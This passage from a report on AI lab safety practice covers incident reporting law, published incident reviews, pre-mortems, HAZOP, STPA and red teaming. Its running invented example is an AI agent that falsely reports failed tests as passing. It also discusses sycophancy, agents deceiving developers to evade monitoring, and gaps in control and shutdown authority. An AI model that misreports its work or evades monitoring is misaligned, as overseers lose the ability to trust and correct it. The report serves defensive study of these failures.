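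In the invented example, a blameless review could find that the release team accepted the agent's test reports because the lab had told them the agent was reliable. The review should still give the head of testing a date for sending results straight to the release system. If that date passes with no repair and no explanation, it is fair to ask the head of testing why.

### What the law requires AI labs to report

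Until recently, American AI labs could usually decide whether to tell anyone about a safety incident. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

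The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control over the model only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring is reportable even if no harm results, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

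These provisions therefore would not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, as long as nobody was hurt. They almost certainly would not cover the three false reports either. But if an agent in internal use faked its test results to escape monitoring, the developer would have to make the first judgement about whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, even though the developer has an interest in the answer.

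The law requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers don't have to identify a cause, a repair or an owner. The state can keep reports confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Large developers that fail to report can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

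European rules require more information about the response to an incident. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

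Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. They have to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. These reports should include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and what the developer has done or plans to do in response. They should also describe any related patterns the developer has found, including data on near misses.

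Near misses can therefore support a European report about a serious incident, but a near miss on its own usually creates no duty to report. Requiring labs to report every one would produce a huge number of reports and the same problems hospitals have had. A voluntary system like NASA's would suit near misses better, with protection for reporters and a host that neither regulates the labs nor competes with them. Competitors could then learn of a new kind of failure before it hurt anyone, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's.

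### What labs publish about their own incidents

Some labs publish reviews without being legally required to, and the best explain causes in detail. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The review lists when each fault appeared and when engineers fixed it. Anthropic also admitted that its own tests had missed problems users were complaining about. It promised more sensitive tests, more continuous checks on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints, but gave no owner or completion date for these changes.

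In its review of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI was similarly frank about what testers had noticed and the company had missed. But its promise to give testers' impressions more weight is harder to verify than a server repair, because outsiders can't see how the company weighs those impressions.

A review can blame one person and leave a weakness in place, as happened at Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 its chatbot, Grok, received an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture had made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction. In May somebody made another unauthorised change, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

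This time xAI said the change had circumvented its review process. It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, publish the instructions, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. Requiring a review is a stronger remedy than expecting staff to absorb a culture, provided nobody can bypass it. In July Grok praised Hitler after an update that xAI traced to a different part of the code, and the fault lasted 16 hours. The checks promised in May concerned who could change Grok's instructions, and round-the-clock monitoring did not stop the fault quickly.

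xAI publicly described the cause of each incident, so readers can compare them, but they can't tell whether the company finished every repair it promised in May or who was responsible for each one. A lab can provide this information without identifying individual engineers by publishing a job title and a deadline for each repair, then adding the result of a later test.

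## Pre-mortems: assuming that the plan has already failed

A pre-mortem is like an incident review held before anything has gone wrong. The team assumes that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method, which takes a few hours at most. Companies and nuclear sites use it, but researchers have tested it only a handful of times.

### Klein's procedure

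*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a session that starts after the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally hold back because raising them seems impolitic. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps taking turns until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

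A pre-mortem relies on what Klein calls "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already happened. Because the leader has declared the failure certain, nobody has to argue about whether it will occur. An engineer who names a flaw is doing what the leader asked, not attacking a colleague's work. The exercise can also bring out concerns that few people would volunteer in an ordinary planning meeting. At one very large company, an executive attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to interest waning when the chief executive retired.

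Another session involved a team building software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Asking for comments doesn't have the same effect as a pre-mortem, even among people who have come to learn the method. McDermott (2023) attended Klein's 2022 masterclass, where participants noticed oddities in a plan but stayed silent when he invited comments. McDermott had first come across pre-mortems as a new graduate at Klein's company, and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful. Junior staff in a pre-mortem may therefore worry about seeming dull instead of disloyal.

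### What the 30 per cent refers to

Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People who recommend pre-mortems often repeat the figure. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors to the US Department of Energy, gives it as an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

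*The premortem* (Collins) describes an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. A team that would normally list ten reasons might therefore list 13, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so we don't know whether the extra three would be correct, important or within the team's power to fix.

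Asking people for a longer list of ways a plan might fail could make them more confident in it. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. How easily the thoughts came to mind mattered, as well as their content. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way a plan could fail may take that as a sign that the plan is sound, so a leader shouldn't require a set number.

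### Whether the reasons are any good

To assess the quality of the risks that teams identify, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to use either brainstorming or a pre-mortem. Every team got the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as good. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting the potentially catastrophic risks that the original planners had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based.

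Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), is the best evidence that pre-mortems improve what a team thinks of, but its sample was small, since 101 people make at most 25 teams. It found the pre-mortem superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that other tests showed no clear advantage. The panel could also compare the teams' answers with what had happened, which nobody can do for an AI failure without precedent.

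It is less clear whether people have to assume failure or just think hard about it. In one experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. Those who did a pre-mortem didn't list significantly more reasons for failure than those who imagined a worst-case scenario. When another 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem did produce more reasons. An AI release is probably more like the unfamiliar plan.

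The largest record from real projects is EFCOG's review of 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The sessions lasted about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of 425 risks that ended up on the projects' official registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from pre-mortems. Staff found the rest later by reviewing each project activity by activity. The comparison favours the pre-mortem because it came first and was credited with any risk that both methods would have found. The proportion of risks that were serious was roughly the same for both methods. A team that stopped after its pre-mortem would have missed some serious risks, so a lab needs structured hazard analysis as well.

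### Lower confidence and what people do with it

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. The students judged the plan only on paper, so their lower confidence was not necessarily more accurate.

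Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered how their university should respond to a security breach. Those who explained why the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who explained its success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

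The largest set of studies is less encouraging than Klein and Veinott had reason to hope. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report a pilot and three preregistered studies, for which they committed to their plans in advance. Of the 2,345 participants, 937 predicted basketball results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams in the pilot. Depending on the study, some imagined that they had failed and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

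People who did a pre-mortem became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. They did no more than the others to improve their results. The samples were large enough that a big effect on action would probably have shown up.

These participants were working alone on personal tasks, and someone predicting a basketball game can't control much of it. On an engineering team, a colleague can name the mistake you left off your own list. But the whole team can also agree to blame its imagined failure on someone else, such as the vendor of its test software, as comfortably as an individual blames bad luck.

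Pre-mortems did change behaviour in a study of officer cadets. According to *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. They used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and fixated less on one approach, without taking longer overall. The cadets carried out each plan themselves, so there was no gap between planning and action in which somebody could forget a warning or hand it to another department.

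Software teams can identify a hazard and its remedy in a pre-mortem and still not change their plans. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team came up with 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler.

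Any structured conversation before starting work might also provide much of the benefit. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (2023), Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues had some of 119 three-person teams discuss five questions before solving puzzles: what they expected, what they wanted to achieve, what could help, what could get in the way, and what exactly they planned to do. These teams solved more puzzles and communicated more openly than teams without the discussion. The researchers didn't compare their method with a pre-mortem, so the result doesn't show which is better. Their discussion ends with a plan of action, which Klein's procedure leaves until after the meeting.

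### Could imagining a catastrophe make people fatalistic?

A release manager who spends an hour explaining how the lab's agent caused a disaster might end up believing the disaster is inevitable. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a hypothetical event as more likely after explaining how it came about. This effect may help correct a team's overconfidence, but it could also raise someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is without any new evidence.

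A pre-mortem can't show how likely a plan is to fail, because the team begins by assuming that it has failed. The team can, however, estimate how likely each cause would be if the plan failed. Suppose the team thinks that a learned habit of reporting success would account for 60 per cent of serious failures. The chance of a serious failure from this cause is then 1.2 per cent if the overall chance of serious failure is 2 per cent, and 12 per cent if the overall chance is 20 per cent. Because the team has to estimate that overall chance separately, the leader should tell people clearly when to stop pretending that the plan has failed.

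Blaming outside causes is closer to fatalism. "A competitor forced us to rush" could be a true explanation of an AI catastrophe, but the release team can't act on it. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells teams to discard any scenario they have no control over. That would keep the discussion practical, but it would also exclude events that a team could prepare for even though it can't prevent them.

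A team can plan its response to failures it can't prevent. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe their project to lend tablets to people with little computer experience and connect them to tutors. Their six-member team listed failures such as server outages and lost phone signals. They couldn't stop these, so they planned to detect them and tell users that the problem was temporary and not their fault. Similarly, an AI lab can't stop a competitor from releasing first, but it can decide beforehand which tests it will still finish if that happens.

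None of these experiments measured fatalism. In the study by Veinott and colleagues, participants' confidence recovered, which suggests that people don't stay hopeless if they go on to discuss remedies. That would fit the research on efficacy. *Kennedy School 'Pre-Mortem' Warns Firms Must Act Now on AI-Enabled Terror Risk* (2026) describes an October 2026 pre-mortem in which Harvard Kennedy School took this approach, setting out possible steps alongside the threats. But writing down a remedy can restore confidence before anyone has carried it out. Judging by the game developers, a lab should worry about this premature relief at least as much as despair.

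### From a list to a changed plan

In Klein's method, the project manager reviews the list of reasons for failure after the session. The manager often has the most invested in the plan, and the others may never learn which reasons he or she set aside. At Savannah River, the whole team suggests a response to every risk before the meeting ends. Bettin and colleagues added a second silent round for proposing solutions. Their two sessions produced 33 solutions, 15 of which nobody on the team had considered before.

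The team then has to choose which risks to follow up, because nobody can follow up 30 at once. The Alliance for Decision Education recommends scoring each scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for impact, and adding the scores. An almost certain nuisance could then score 12 (10 plus 2) and rank above a very unlikely catastrophe that scores 11 (1 plus 10). EFCOG suggests giving each person three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. This is quick, but a hazard that only one engineer understands may get only one note. It would be sensible to follow up the cause with the worst consequences as well, however few people voted for it.

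Writers also disagree about whether a pre-mortem should be able to stop a plan. Koller and Lovallo recommend holding one after the decision to proceed, to reduce the risks without reopening the decision. They say this changes people's incentives. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted would improve the plan but not cause it to be abandoned. That is good enough for most business plans. If a release could do catastrophic harm, though, the option to stop it may matter most, and a pre-mortem limited to improvements rules that out.

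Koller and Lovallo still have a point, because people may write less freely if their list could cancel a colleague's project. A lab can keep much of the benefit by letting only the results of later tests, not the list, stop the release. Brown (2026), in *Decide How It Ends*, borrows the idea of "kill criteria" from Annie Duke, one of the researchers who found that pre-mortems produced no extra action. A kill criterion is a measurable state and a date that the team sets before starting, like the limits in a safety framework. Brown adds the name of a person who can end the project, and wants the project's sponsor to sign the rule before receiving any money.

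Delay can also do harm. Klein now teaches a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction, according to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*. At an AI lab, this would give the release manager a fair chance to explain what harm waiting could do.

### A pre-mortem for the invented release

With nine days to go, the invented lab is late. EFCOG advises holding a pre-mortem early in a project, when criticism causes less guilt and people haven't committed to a course they can't reverse. A session of 90 minutes is still worth having. The release manager, the evaluators, the head of testing and the engineers who trained the agent should all attend. So should somebody from outside the project, whom EFCOG calls a "wild card". Koller and Lovallo advise against letting the chief executive or the project's champion run the meeting, so an engineer from another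 team leads it and reads out this prompt:

> It is six months from now. We released the agent on schedule, and the release was the worst failure in the lab's history. People outside the lab were seriously harmed. Don't discuss how likely this was, because it has happened. Write down every reason you can think of for the failure, including the awkward ones. At least one should be something we did or failed to do.

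The prompt leaves out the three false test reports so that people also look for other causes. Experiments support telling people that the failure has happened, though most of them measured how many reasons people listed and how confident they remained. Asking for a cause within the team is a judgement call, meant to offset the habit of blaming outsiders that Gandhi and colleagues found.

Everyone then writes in silence for ten minutes. Bettin and colleagues allowed two minutes, and teams at Savannah River take up to 20. The evidence that silence helps is indirect. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in a group than when they brainstorm alone, but none of these studies compared a silent pre-mortem with a spoken one.

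Next, people read out one reason at a time, beginning with the most junior and ending with the release manager. This reverses Klein's order. A manager who starts with an embarrassing admission might encourage everyone else, but a bland first reason could lead them to skip the boldest items on their lists. None of the experiments compared the two orders, so putting the senior person last is also a judgement call.

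The leader now announces that the failure was imaginary. After a second silent round, for solutions, the team votes and chooses three causes. For each one it agrees on a test to finish by the sixth day, three days before the planned release:

| Imagined cause | Test | Owner | The lab holds the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had learned to report success whatever happened | Give it 300 tasks in which a test is bound to fail, and compare its reports with the logs | Lead evaluator | It makes any false report, or the test is unfinished |
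| Nobody noticed false reports after launch | Plant 50 false reports and see whether the monitoring software flags them | Head of testing | The software misses any of them, or the test is unfinished |
| The lab took days to withdraw the agent | Rehearse withdrawing it from every customer | Release manager | The rehearsal takes more than an hour, or nobody has held it |

The 300 tasks fill a gap in the original evidence, because nobody knew how many of the 400 runs contained a failed test. If the agent makes no false report in any of the 300, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of misreporting failed tests is about 1 per cent. If the software flags all 50 planted reports, it could still miss up to about 6 per cent of similar ones. Both figures hold only if the tasks and planted reports resemble those in real use.

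At the end of the meeting, the release manager signs the table and agrees in writing that the head of evaluations can hold the release if any of the conditions is met. This part of the protocol relies most on judgement. The game developers show that teams can leave a pre-mortem with good solutions and still not change course, but no experiment has tested whether owners, dates and stop conditions would have made them change it. The reason for writing the conditions down is practical. If it turns out on the sixth day that two of the 300 reports are false, the evaluator won't have to persuade anyone that two is enough to hold the release.

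## Facilitated hazard analysis: asking how harm could happen before asking how likely it is

A pre-mortem collects only the causes of failure that people think of in a few minutes, so it can miss serious risks. In a hazard analysis, a facilitator leads a team through a system part by part and asks the same few questions about each. The team works out how harm could happen before estimating how likely it is, because a team that starts with likelihood can drop a hazard before understanding it.

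### HAZOP: "no", "more" and "reverse"

Three people at Imperial Chemical Industries began developing the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in 1963 while reviewing the design of a phenol plant, according to *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025). It became standard after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The site's operator had fitted a bypass pipe around a cracked vessel without fully assessing the change, and the pipe leaked.

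*Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The team divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a length of pipe, and states what each one is meant to do. It then combines guidewords with properties such as flow and temperature to identify possible deviations. "No flow" might mean a blockage, "more temperature" a runaway reaction, and "reverse flow" a defective valve. Other guidewords include "less", "as well as", "other than", "early" and "late". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed.

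In the invented example, one node is the agent's test report, which is meant to match the test log. One row of the worksheet might read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword and property | Reverse result |
| Deviation | The agent reports a pass when the test failed |
| Possible causes | A fault in the test software, or a habit the agent learned in training |
| Consequences | Faulty code goes into use, and the lab trusts false results in its own safety work |
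| Existing safeguards | Engineers sometimes rerun a test |
| Action | Send results from the test software straight to the release system |
| Owner and date | Head of testing, by the sixth day |

The evaluators already knew about this deviation, but other guidewords lead to new deviations. With "no result", the agent sends no report and the release system treats that as a pass. With "more", the agent reruns an unreliable test until it passes and reports only the last run. With "late", the report arrives after an engineer has approved the code.

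### STPA: which instructions could be unsafe

In a HAZOP, the team looks for departures from what the designers intended. But a system can also cause harm when every part works as intended, so System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), starts from the harm.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of the controllers, which are the people, teams or programs that give instructions, showing who or what each one instructs and what information comes back. Next, the team asks four questions about each instruction, called a control action. Finally, it works out why each unsafe action might happen.

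Suppose the loss is serious harm to people outside the lab, and the dangerous state is that an agent is in use whose false reports nobody can detect. One control action is the release manager's order to hold the release:

| Question | How the order could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| What if the manager doesn't give it? | The lab ships without knowing what caused the false reports |
| What if the manager does give it? | Customers keep using an older agent with a worse fault |
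| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The lab's own teams have already begun using the agent for safety work |
| What if it lasts too long or ends too soon? | The manager lifts the hold before anyone has independently tested the patch |

The last step is to ask why a competent manager would lift the hold too soon. The manager would probably have read a report that the patch had passed its tests. If the agent ran those tests, the manager is relying on the agent's own results to decide whether to trust it, and everyone could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous system. The lab needs a rule that nobody lifts a hold based only on the agent's own report, and the lead evaluator could have until Friday to add it to the release procedure.

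### Why nobody has to volunteer a doubt

In a HAZOP, as in a pre-mortem, naming a problem is part of the task. The facilitator asks everyone how a result could be reversed, and whoever answers helps complete the worksheet. Nobody needs solid data to answer, because the question is how a false report could happen, not whether it will. STPA's four questions work the same way. Unlike a pre-mortem, HAZOP and STPA also direct people to parts of the system that nobody was worried about.

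This advantage is an inference from how the meetings work. Researchers have mostly counted the hazards teams find, which doesn't show how many doubts people still keep to themselves.

Someone also has to agree to hold the meeting. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed hospital units for six months as they tried FMEA, a related method in which a team asks how each step of a process could fail. Staff proposed 19 reviews but completed only 8. Lack of time prevented 7, and in 3 cases the person in charge thought the review unnecessary.

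### What the facilitator does

Feltoe (2013) writes in *HAZOP Failure* that the leader's main responsibility is the quality of the review. Ensuring that quality is easier for someone with no stake in the release date.

Much of the facilitator's job is to keep finding hazards separate from rating and solving them. Safety consultants Miller and Lakhani warn that teams dismiss severe scenarios because they seem unlikely or would require two things to go wrong at once. Yet major accidents usually involve several failures. Miller and Lakhani suggest assuming that the harm has happened and asking how anyone would detect and limit it. When someone says "that would never happen", the facilitator can write down the scenario and promise to discuss its likelihood later. Discussing solutions can also take over a meeting, since two engineers can easily spend an hour redesigning one part. Mocellin and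 colleagues have the team suggest simple safeguards for minor hazards on the spot, but allow it to leave significant hazards for later.

In a HAZOP, the team describes the consequences of a hazard as if the protective systems weren't there, and lists those systems in a separate column. When a designer argues that a hazard doesn't count because an existing safeguard would catch it, the team records the safeguard but keeps the hazard, and the facilitator can ask whether the safeguard would really work. Risktec's *The Leading Edge* gives the example of an operator who assures the team that it is routine to run 300 metres in full protective equipment, in 48°C heat, to reach an emergency valve. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a reviewer who is supposed to read hundreds of pages of agent logs in a morning.

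Quiet members often know things that the design documents leave out. A facilitator can ask a junior engineer a factual question, such as "What do you see on your screen when that report arrives?", before the designer explains what should appear. In *Rethinking HAZOP Leadership*, a survey by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, 66 per cent of respondents considered a leader's interpersonal skills as important as technical competence, and another 26 per cent considered them more important. Miller and Lakhani would rather postpone a session than hold it without the people who operate the system.

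Each action also needs an owner and a deadline. Managers can still decline an action, but guidance from the US workplace safety regulator recommends that they do so in writing, with evidence that the analysis contains factual errors, that the action isn't needed to protect workers, that an alternative gives enough protection, or that the action is infeasible. The person who raised the hazard can then check the reason. Miller and Lakhani say that companies often decline recommendations without giving any of these reasons.

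### How much depends on who is in the room

Two teams can review the same system and find different hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of five people with matching jobs at a service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group spent two hours answering structured "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA and found 72. Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other, even though the same facilitators led both groups, which should have made the lists more alike.

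Together, the two groups found 103 different risks. If they had searched independently and every risk was equally easy to find, their overlap of 30 would imply a total of roughly 146 (61 × 72 ÷ 30), so both groups would have missed about 43. The true total was probably higher, because some risks are harder to find than others.

The groups differed in both their members and their method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. The groups identified few of the same risks and disagreed about how severe those were, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the people. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) reviews HAZOP's limits and likewise concludes that success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how team members interact.

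Teams can also miss hazards that their own organisation has on file. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked the work of two hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed omitted doses, although these accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database. Only 14 of the 70 staff invited to the reviews took part. A lab could avoid the same mistake by bringing its incident and near-miss reports to the meeting. It would probably also learn more from two short reviews by different teams than from one long one.

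### Bargaining over a cell

After listing the hazards, teams often rate them on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Mocellin and colleagues value the matrix as a simple way to make risks visible and help managers decide. But when a hazard's rating determines what happens to the project, people have a reason to argue about the rating instead of the hazard.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes such a matrix, which OpenAI used for Codex, an early model that wrote code. If a catastrophic hazard was "occasional" or more frequent, the company had to stop operations and fix it immediately. If it was "remote", upper management could accept or reject the risk, and if it was "improbable", the risk was acceptable with a management review. In one sample entry, about biased code, controls such as usage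 policies and better documentation lower the likelihood from "probable" to "occasional". Because the harm is rated one step below catastrophic, this change lets upper management decide whether to accept the risk, when the company would otherwise have to stop operations.

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that numerical estimates weren't always possible for such a new system. They don't report anyone at OpenAI bargaining over the ratings. But when nobody has data to distinguish "remote" from "improbable", a release team with a deadline could get a lower likelihood rating just by arguing for the other word.

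FMEA teams commonly score severity, probability and difficulty of detection out of ten, then multiply the scores. Shebl and colleagues point out that this is mathematically invalid because the scores only give a rank order. A failure with a severity of 3 can get the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8. Scores also vary between people. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, individual radiotherapy staff differed by more than 5 points on at least one score for 17 of 34 possible failures. The staff then settled the scores by consensus in a meeting, which can hide the disagreement and favour whoever argues best.

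Team members can reduce the bargaining by rating each hazard privately, discussing it, then rating it again and recording the spread. If they still can't choose between two cells, the lab could require the one that sends the decision to someone more senior. The lab should set this rule, like a release limit, well before the team needs it.

### Hazard analysis at AI companies

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The interviews took place in mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers introduced the practitioners to two hazard analysis methods, STPA and FMEA. The practitioners liked the structure but doubted that it would work for models with many uses or no defined use. They also expected resistance from product teams, because companies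 judged those teams on launches. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions, and several people wanted evidence that STPA worked before trying it.

Later work has consisted mainly of worked examples. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) concluded from three case studies that STPA's steps apply readily to AI systems, and tested its guidelines on graduate students. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published scenario in which a lab uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. One control action was to shut the agent down if it tried to send confidential code outside the company. The analysis showed how the shutdown could come too late if competitive pressure made research leaders want to finish an important job, the security staff lacked the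 authority to overrule them, and the lab settled for closer monitoring.

Mylius acknowledges that finding extra causes doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods, because the published scenario was never meant to be exhaustive. A Google pilot on the reliability of its services provides stronger evidence that STPA can be practical. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though such judgements are easier in hindsight.

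Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a generic lab with an internal coding agent, reconstructed from companies' public documents. Those documents named someone who can expand a deployment, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict it. The companies may have assigned that authority privately, but outsiders can't check.

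They also found that an order to stop the agent could come too late even if everyone did their job. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning may arrive after the code is in use. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and then just confirm what the agent said it did. Tests of the model alone would find none of these problems. Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that these problems occur in practice, and chose not to rate them because outsiders lack the data.

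### Can these methods handle learned behaviour?

Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside partly because it depends on well-defined parts with a clear design intent. A chemical engineer can say which way the liquid in a pipe should flow, but nobody specified how the agent decides what to report, because it learned that in training. In interviews by Rismani and colleagues, one researcher made a similar point about FMEA, saying that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it.

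The objection is much stronger against analysing the inside of a model than against analysing how a lab uses one. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) examines functions and the data that passes between them. A lab can specify that a test report should match the log, and can ask what would happen if the report were false without knowing why the agent wrote it. It can deal with the problem of unlimited uses by analysing one use at a time.

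Learned behaviour still creates two difficulties. The team may not imagine what the agent could do, so it needs test results as well as guidewords. For this reason, Khlaaf and colleagues measured what Codex could do before analysing its hazards. The team's answers also go out of date. In their sample table, Khlaaf and colleagues rated it "improbable" that Codex would help malicious groups build weapons systems, because it could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that reason no longer holds. A lab should reopen the worksheet whenever it changes the model, and check any safeguards tuned to the old one.

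### When the worksheet replaces judgement

A full worksheet can make a team think it has found everything. Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives people false confidence that the analysis is comprehensive. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, had missed the danger. Many people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Mylius cites the review as a reason to keep STPA focused on action.

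Language models increase this danger because they can fill in hundreds of rows quickly. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest possible causes of unsafe actions, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. One hazard it identifies is a tool emailing its report while errors in the analysis remain unresolved.

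A model may well suggest a deviation that the team missed. But if it writes the worksheet alone, nobody asks the engineer who reruns the tests what she has noticed. The release manager could have the team work through the guidewords first and then compare the team's answers with those of a model, preferably one other than the agent under review. A week later, the facilitator could pick a few rows at random and ask their owners what they have changed.

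## Red teams and assigned critics

The people who built a system usually take part in its hazard analysis. A lab can also use a red team, a group it assigns to find failures in a system or plan that others made. Red teams test a model to see whether it fails, and they challenge the plan or the written argument for its safety.

### Testing a model and challenging an argument

In the invented example, the red team could test the agent on the 300 tasks from the pre-mortem. Two false reports would show that the problem is real, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

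A critic of the argument would start with the lab's written case for release. Suppose the lab wrote that monitoring software would catch any false report. The critic could ask whether the software reads the test log or only the agent's account of it. If it reads only the agent's account, it can't check that account against the log, and the critic has refuted the claim without running a new test.

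Testing can provide strong evidence of a failure but can rarely rule one out. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit without harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the tests, past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, so a critic could accept every test result and still dispute the conclusion.

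### What experiments on devil's advocates found

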